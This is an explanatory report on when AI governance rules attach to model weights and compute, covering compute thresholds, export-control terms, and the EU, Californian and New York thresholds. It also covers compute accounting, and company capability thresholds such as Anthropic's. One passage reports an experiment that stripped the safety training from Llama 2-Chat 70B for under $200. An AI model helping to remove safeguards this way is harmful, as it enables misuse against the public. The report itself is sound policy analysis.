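# When Controls Attach to AI Model Weights and Compute: Thresholds, Custody and Transfer

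## What a governance trigger is and what it attaches to

In AI governance, a trigger is the condition that makes a rule's obligations apply. Laws, export controls, AI companies' own safety policies and private contracts all have triggers. Many triggers contain a threshold, a value that some measured quantity must pass. For example, a government might require a report from any developer who uses more than a stated amount of computation to train a model. Other triggers depend on an act, such as sending a file abroad. In rules on the most capable systems, usually known as frontier AI, triggers tend to attach to two assets, a model's weights and the computing power that trains and runs it.

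### Models and the machines that run them

Frontier models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. ("Parameters", the usual measure of a model's size, also include a second kind of learned number.) Software sets the weights during training, without a programmer choosing them. It shows the model an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computation. One form of post-training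 is fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data, and anyone with the weights and some hardware can do it.

Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, which doesn't change the weights. A developer can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight", or keep them on its own servers and let customers send questions over the internet.

Model M, a hypothetical model, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Running it requires the weights, the architecture (the plan of how its units connect) and enough hardware.

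That hardware consists of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once. Several chips sit in a server, fast cables join servers into a cluster, and a data center is the building that supplies power and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Running a single copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen, though serving millions of users takes many times that number.

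Training compute and chip performance are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. Chip performance is the number of these operations a chip can do per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, chip performance is the car's speed. Rules on models are usually based on training compute, while rules on chips are usually based on performance.

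### The six elements

A simple hypothetical rule might require a company to notify a regulator 30 days before it gives anyone outside the company a complete copy of the weights of a model with more than one trillion parameters. Like any other trigger, this rule has six elements.

| Element | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the rule is about | Model weights |
| Quantity measured | What someone has to count or estimate | Number of parameters |
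| Threshold | The value the quantity must pass | One trillion |
| Event | What has to happen | Handing a complete copy to an outsider |
| Party | Who must act | The company that hands it over |
| Duty | What that party must do | Notify the regulator 30 days before |

A flaw in any one element can keep the duty from applying. Model M has 2.4 trillion parameters, well over the threshold, but if "parameters" means only those used to process a given token, the count is 100 billion, a tenth of the threshold, and the developer has no duty. A company that sent 95% of the file would also have no duty, because it would not have sent a complete copy. The duty falls only on the company that hands over the weights, so a recipient that passes them to a third party might not have to give notice, depending on how a court read "a company".

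Events come in three broad kinds. A quantity can cross a level, as when a training run passes a stated number of operations. Someone can hold an asset, and because holding continues over time, it can support continuing duties such as guarding the asset. Or someone can transfer the asset. Some rules barely use one element of the trigger. For example, a ban on sending a certain chip to a certain country may apply to even a single chip, so the rule depends on the transfer and not on the quantity.

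### Stand-ins for danger

Regulators worry that a model might help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. They cannot measure that risk directly, so the quantity in a trigger, such as a parameter count, is nearly always a proxy. The Institute for Law & AI describes the goal as a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they emphasize what people can measure, even when people cannot fully measure the underlying risk.

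Lawmakers accept a crude number largely because it is usable. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until there is a model to test. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold does not affect universities and small firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that simple proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers favour thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending.

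Such a trigger produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that meets the trigger, such as a trillion-parameter translation model whose maker must wait 30 days under the invented rule for no good reason. A false negative is a dangerous case that does not meet it, such as a 200-billion-parameter model that was trained intensively on virology and is released without notice to anyone. Lowering the threshold to 100 billion would cover the virology model, but also many harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so to reduce both, the regulator needs a better quantity to measure.

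How much each error matters depends on the duty. If the duty is to send a letter, false positives do little harm and the threshold can be low, but the same threshold seems reckless for a ban. This is the best argument for the position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that training compute should serve as a filter to identify models for closer examination, and should not be decisive on its own.

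Proxies also become less accurate over time. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that held for three years, a developer could reach a given level of performance with a sixteenth of the computation, and dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also avoid thresholds deliberately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies may game thresholds and definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. A developer could easily stop at 990 billion parameters, for example, to stay under a trillion-parameter threshold.

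Better enforcement does not solve these problems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states could check each other's use of AI chips. They concede that even robust proof that a training run stayed under a limit does not show whether the limit addressed the real concern.

### Why weights and chips behave differently

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why chips are relatively easy to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few companies dominate key steps in manufacturing them. Chips are also "rivalrous", meaning that two customers cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

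Weights have almost none of these properties. At two bytes per parameter, Model M is a 4.8-terabyte file that fits on a few ordinary disks and would take a little over an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The sender keeps the original, and the transfer need not leave any outward sign. The developer can exclude people while the file is secret, but not once it is public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of the resulting risks as irreversible. Recipients can also remove built-in safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

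The contrast has limits on the hardware side. An operator can put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still does not know which models run there. Customers can also rent chips from another continent, so inspectors cannot infer where the users are from where the machines are.

Still, the difference between chips and weights should shape which event triggers a rule. A regulator who overlooks a cluster this year may find it next year, so a duty triggered by holding chips can work even when enforcement is slow. A rule on weights should apply by the time they first leak or are handed over, because a rule that takes effect later can protect little. Controls on chips offer a partial backstop, since stolen weights are useless without hardware, but a weak one if a few dozen chips are enough to run a copy.

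### Ownership, custody, control and access

"Holding" a model can mean more than one thing. Suppose a start-up, Alder, developed Model M and owns the rights to it. Alder has no data center, so the only copy of the weights is on servers belonging to Birch, a cloud company. Alder has sold a five-year exclusive licence to Cedar, a software group, which now decides who may use the model, who may fine-tune it and whether a copy may leave Birch's building. Dunmore, a hospital, pays Cedar a fee to send the model questions and get answers back.

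Alder has ownership, Birch has custody, Cedar has control and Dunmore has access. A rule that the "holder" must keep the weights secure makes sense for Birch, which has the locks and guards, but little sense for Alder. A rule about vetting users should apply to Cedar. If a foreign investor buys Alder, the model's owner comes under foreign ownership even though the weights haven't moved. Dunmore gets much of the benefit of Model M without ever seeing its weights.

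Real arrangements can be at least this complicated. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes AI as a stack of components, from computing power to human labour, controlled by different parties with competing interests. The four positions overlap somewhat more for chips. A company that rents out chips can always shut them off, so physical custody brings considerable control, whatever the contract says. Custody of weights may bring much less control, since a cloud company that stores an encrypted file without the key cannot run the model.

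### The vocabulary of export control

When model weights or compute cross a border, the event that triggers a control usually has a technical name. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, make or use something.

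An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If an American firm ships a server full of AI chips to a company in Malaysia, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Indonesia, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another company in Malaysia, or keeps it and puts it to a new use, that is a transfer (in-country). Many such movements need no licence, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), an American-made item stays subject to the regulations however many times it changes hands.

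Information can reach a foreign person without a shipment, and BIS calls this a "release". A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program), or learns either through a spoken or written exchange. A release in the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as entities not incorporated in the United States. A California company that shows controlled source code to a newly arrived foreign engineer has therefore exported it.

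Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Transferring "control, or ownership" to a foreigner, with no shipment and no release, is an export only when the item is a spacecraft. Whether a transfer is an export therefore depends mostly on custody and disclosure. Alder's new foreign parent would not have received an export through the change in control or ownership alone.

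### Main instruments, 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the 2022 controls on advanced chips.
- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- June 2024: the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a training-compute threshold.
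- September 2024: California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which defined the models it covered partly by training compute.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the first US export control on model weights; BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.
- During 2025: twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
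- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53, the subject of the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, with a separate category for developers with revenue above $500 million.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China and Macau.
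- June 2026: a Commerce Department letter told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two Claude models.
- November 2026: a BIS rule extended chip controls to remote access through foreign data centers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports, and formally removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

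## Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as their proxy for danger. The European Union, California and New York all use it, but the EU's main threshold is a tenth of the two states' threshold. Model M's training compute falls between the two thresholds.

### Estimating the total

For a typical language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

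Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. To process a token, the hardware multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. The software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, at a cost of roughly four more. Model M has 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, so:

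6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The calculation counts only active parameters. Using all 2.4 trillion parameters would give 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times as much and above every threshold discussed below that is now in law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For neural networks in general, the Commission multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Model M's idle parameters perform no operations, so they add nothing to the total.

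A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). The Commission's example for an H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish training Model M in 21 days and would take about 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

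The two methods use different inputs, so comparing their results can reveal errors or false reporting. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, recommends that companies report both results. The Commission asks for only one and accepts an error margin of 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose true total was slightly above 10²⁵.

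### The EU's two levels

The AI Act places one set of duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" and a heavier set on providers of those with "systemic risk". Training compute helps identify both groups.

The Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of tasks. The European Commission adopted an indicative criterion that is easier for companies to check. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight models of roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but then discarded several example models below 10²³ because academic groups and non-profits had built them purely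 for research.

A model's capabilities can override this criterion. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A broadly capable model counts as general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold. Model M is a language model trained with 180 times the threshold compute, so its provider has little basis for arguing that it isn't general-purpose. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

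The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, whereas the 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's interpretation of the Act. If a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

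Model M's developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Companies allocate computing power well before a large run, so the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the main training starts, and the notice may arrive before the model exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows with enough certainty that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They point out that a notice sent then contains little information about risk, and suggest fuller notices after training and again when the model is final.

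The developer can send arguments against the presumption with the notice. It bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties stop, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Model M might have a decent case. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 28 times Model M's total. But the Commission would also look at benchmark scores, and Model M's modest compute would not be enough if it performed as well as the leading models.

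The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power reaches ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, which may be harder to establish because it works with proteins and the Commission's indicative criterion refers to language, images or video. The alert system is also new. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

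### Pressure to raise the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP, with reviews twice a year, because the current figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

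*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold in April 2026. An amending regulation took effect that July and delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act raising the threshold by early December 2026.

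The threshold now has consequences because the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### The 10²⁶ line in the United States

The American figure comes from the reporting requirement in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order through Executive Order 14148.

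By then, California legislators had also taken up the figure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that Senate Bill 1047 first covered any model above 10²⁶ operations, and that the version the legislature passed also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, has no cost test and defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law applies to a developer once it starts training such a model, but only developers with high revenue have the heaviest duties.

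New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Neither state appears to have changed it by December 2026. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Consequence of exceeding it | Model M (1.8 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
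| 10²³ | EU, Commission guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model; documentation and copyright duties | Above |
| 10²⁵ | EU, AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation, reporting and security duties | Above |
| 10²⁶ | California, SB 53 | "Frontier model"; mainly transparency duties | Below |
| 10²⁶ | New York, amended RAISE Act | "Frontier model"; similar duties | Below |
| 10²⁶ | US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the federal government | Below |

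Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues above 10²⁴, with licensing or monitoring from 10²². Proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre would begin licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵ and ban training only above 10²⁷. The first two plans would ban Model M, and the other two would regulate it. All four plans base their thresholds on training compute, so they disagree mostly about policy.

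### What goes into the total

The formula covers one training run. Developers do a good deal of other computing to produce a model, and the rules have to specify how much of it to include.

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model). The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models, it must also count the compute used to produce each model's weights.

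The Commission also lets developers leave out safety tests and other evaluations, publicly accessible synthetic data, and exploratory research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers, and the training of a "teacher" in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

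Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would allow fewer exemptions. They propose that developers count all the compute they use on a project, including compute for teacher models and abandoned branches, because a developer could otherwise move most of its work into exempt activities. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out abandoned branches.

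Suppose that 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only Model M's pre-training. Its developer then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to favour successful attempts. The developer also generated private synthetic data, abandoned an earlier run and trained a large teacher model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because there is no backward pass, and training on that token takes another six.

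| Activity | FLOP | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 trillion generated tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | Count | Count |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | Count | Count |
| Abandoned earlier run | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Probably exempt | Count |
| Training the teacher | 7 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Count |
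| **Total** | | **2.8 × 10²⁵** | **1.1 × 10²⁶** |

The same project's training compute is well below 10²⁶ by one method and above it by the other. SB 53's definition doesn't mention teacher models, abandoned runs or synthetic data, so the developer could not be certain whether the project exceeded California's threshold.

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate the danger of narrow accounting. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, excluding the training of R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned. The example is less clear than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts them as a single model for this reason. Anyone adding the two together would have to avoid counting their shared pre-training twice.

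Counting all of a teacher model's training compute towards its student's total can also capture weak models. If a developer distilled a 10²⁶ FLOP model into one small enough to run on a phone, the small model's total would include all 10²⁶ FLOP, however weak it was. The Commission's exemption avoids that false positive, but it also exempts a distilled model that is nearly as capable as its teacher. Neither rule is right in both cases, because the teacher's compute is a poor measure of how much of its ability the student kept.

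Casper and colleagues accept two exemptions. First, developers would not count the compute used to make open models and data that they obtained free from others, partly because it is often impossible to trace. Regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, since a developer could otherwise avoid counting compute by publishing a half-finished model and then downloading it. The second exemption covers work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer gives a written justification that an auditor can check. Without this exemption, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work.

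They would also set separate triggers for compute and cost, so that exceeding either would be enough. The final version of SB 1047 required both, so a developer could have avoided coverage by keeping either one below its threshold.

### The case for compute

Advocates of compute thresholds point out that a developer can estimate compute in advance, that outsiders can verify it, and that only well-funded companies reach a high threshold. Erben and colleagues conclude that other metrics do worse on these criteria.

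Outsiders can verify a developer's total training compute more easily in principle than in practice. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, and a regulator could compare those records with the developer's report. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and the former US regime relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. One cloud company's records also don't cover a developer's own data centers or its work with other providers. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to disguise the training, but no one has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion.

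Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would probably catch only large discrepancies. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose totals it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the estimate for Model M below 10²⁵.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it tried to list every public model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It identified 33 by about mid-2025, many from rough estimates, and found another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. A regulator that uses legal powers to demand records should do better.

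The number of models above each line has risen quickly:

- At least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, by Epoch AI's count.
- The 33 models above 10²⁵ included GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, which OpenAI released in March 2023.
- Only two of those 33 had estimates above 10²⁶: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, for which the figure was speculative.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It counted only models with a new large training run, so a law that counted each fine-tuned version as a separate model would cover more.

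A compute threshold covers few models at first and more over time if nobody changes it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier will, two years later, cover models trained with only about 1/25 of the compute used at the frontier.

### Where the measure fails

*Algorithmic progress.* The research cited earlier found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months. If that rate holds, another developer could match Model M with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, about eight months later. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this would take two and a half years.

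Good measurements of this rate are scarce. Erben and colleagues call the necessary experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund some. Epoch AI reports that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and smaller models contribute to that decline, so it doesn't measure gains in training efficiency, but it shows how quickly and unevenly the price of a given ability falls.

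Most of those asking for a change to the threshold want it raised, although algorithmic progress seems to be a reason to lower it. The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. It has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but it has to rise with the frontier if it is meant to identify the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues favor the second purpose and would aim to cover the top 10 to 20 models. One option they describe is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the benchmark, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Model M would fall below it.

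The AI Act's wording supports their view because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a virology model doesn't become safer because someone has trained a bigger one. Society may learn to defend itself against an older model, as Erben and colleagues suggest, and regulators can examine only a limited number of models. These reasons justify spending less effort on older models only if they hold for the particular danger.

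The same amount of training compute produces different capabilities in different fields. Epoch AI identified no image generator and no publicly disclosed biology model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3, a strong image model, used less than 10²³ FLOP, according to its developers. A threshold designed for chatbots will almost certainly miss specialised models such as ESM3, a biology model. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a separate, lower threshold for biology, which ESM3 would have exceeded tenfold. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, objects more generally that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the AI Act's original, technology-neutral design. Adding thresholds for more fields would close some of the gaps but move the law further from that design.

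Developers used to get most of a model's ability from pre-training. Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have put more compute into later stages, such as reinforcement learning. The Commission and SB 53 partly address this by including reinforcement learning in a model's cumulative compute. But the total is harder to estimate in advance, because a developer may keep training for as long as the results improve. Model M's developer could cross a threshold months after release, which is why the Commission expects companies to monitor the total throughout a model's life.

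A finished model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and picks the best attempt. Both methods use more inference-time compute but add nothing to training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. Ansari offers no measurement for that hundredfold reduction, and it surely varies by task, since repeated attempts help most where someone can recognise a correct answer. Still, it is hard to dispute that extra inference can replace some training. Anyone using a model can choose to use more compute on a question, so a threshold based only on training compute misses some of what the model can do.

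### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these faults but argue, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* does, that compute should only be a filter. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that regulators should not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, and Erben and colleagues take a similar view. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three papers, so they are not fully independent.

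A compute threshold used as a filter needs a second stage that can correct its errors, and existing laws differ on this. In the EU, a company can rebut the presumption that applies above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Even so, the heavier duties start as soon as a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, before anyone has examined it. California and New York have no comparable second stage. They classify models as frontier or not by whether they exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of test results. This does limited harm to companies above the threshold, because their duties are mostly about transparency, but it means the states cannot cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

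The filter argument is a much better defence against false positives than against false negatives. An evaluator can clear a harmless model that the filter flags, but never sees a dangerous one that it misses. Algorithmic progress, distillation and inference-time compute all produce false negatives, so the argument is weakest against the most important objections.

The EU's lower threshold helps by giving the AI Office some view of models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation that the office can request, though it would still need a reason to ask. A sensible filter would therefore have a low threshold and light duties, with the expensive obligations depending on something closer to the risk itself. Raising the EU's upper threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a regulator with few staff, but that regulator would then rely more on designation, the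 least tested part of the system.

### Triggers at inference

Some researchers would add obligations at inference, when people use a model. Ansari keeps training thresholds as a preliminary screen and examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen of these methods rely on technology that a major provider already deploys commercially.

Those ratings mean that the basic technology exists, not that it would work as regulation. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person checked seven of the twenty. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

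Choosing the quantity to measure is harder still. Model M performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. If its customers generated a trillion tokens a day, its cumulative inference compute would exceed its training compute in 90 days. A threshold on cumulative inference would mostly measure how much a model is used, because a homework helper could reach that total as easily as a tool for designing weapons.

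A threshold for each task would make more sense. Having Model M write 100 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many as a 1,000-token answer. A provider could flag requests of that size, but it would also flag many mathematicians and programmers, and a customer could avoid notice by splitting the work among several accounts. To detect this, providers would have to identify their customers and compare what they were doing, which Ansari acknowledges intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run.

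Inference compute may therefore be more useful as a condition of testing than as a separate trigger for controls. Before deciding how dangerous Model M is, an evaluator could give it a large amount of compute for reasoning and repeated attempts, without monitoring every customer. That would reveal abilities that appear only with extra compute, as long as the tests were realistic and the amount was similar to what a determined user could obtain. It would also work for open-weight models, which may have no provider to count tokens.

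## Thresholds based on capability, model size or the developer

A compute threshold classifies Model M before anyone knows what the model can do. Under a capability threshold, the developer must test the model for a particular dangerous ability and add safeguards if the model has it. Most capability thresholds come from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic, which adopted its first policy in September 2023, calls the principle "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then stricter safeguards apply.

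### From a harm to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a company first names a harm, such as a pandemic-scale biological attack, and then describes the ability that would make it more likely. The description has to include whom the model would help, because advice that is useless to an expert may help a novice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

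Evaluators can't test for the ability by asking a novice to build a weapon, so they use substitutes. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers trials of how much a model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, questioning by experts, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

The company also needs a safety margin, since models improve between tests. Under Anthropic's first policy, the tests were supposed to give warning while a model's "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, was still a factor of six below the threshold. Anthropic retested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare. It dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature for it to determine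 how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer.

Developers can also build in a margin by adding safeguards when they are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force. This approach seems more robust than a numerical buffer, because a poor test leaves more doubt and so leads to more caution.

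The last step is to apply the safeguard that the policy pairs with the threshold, which the three best-known policies do differently. The table compares the levels for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's policy (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company and level | Ability | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
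| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, searches for ways around the filters, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Substitutes for scarce, world-leading expertise | The same protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice create a known threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
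| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without human help | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm | An approved safety case before general release, and security measures |

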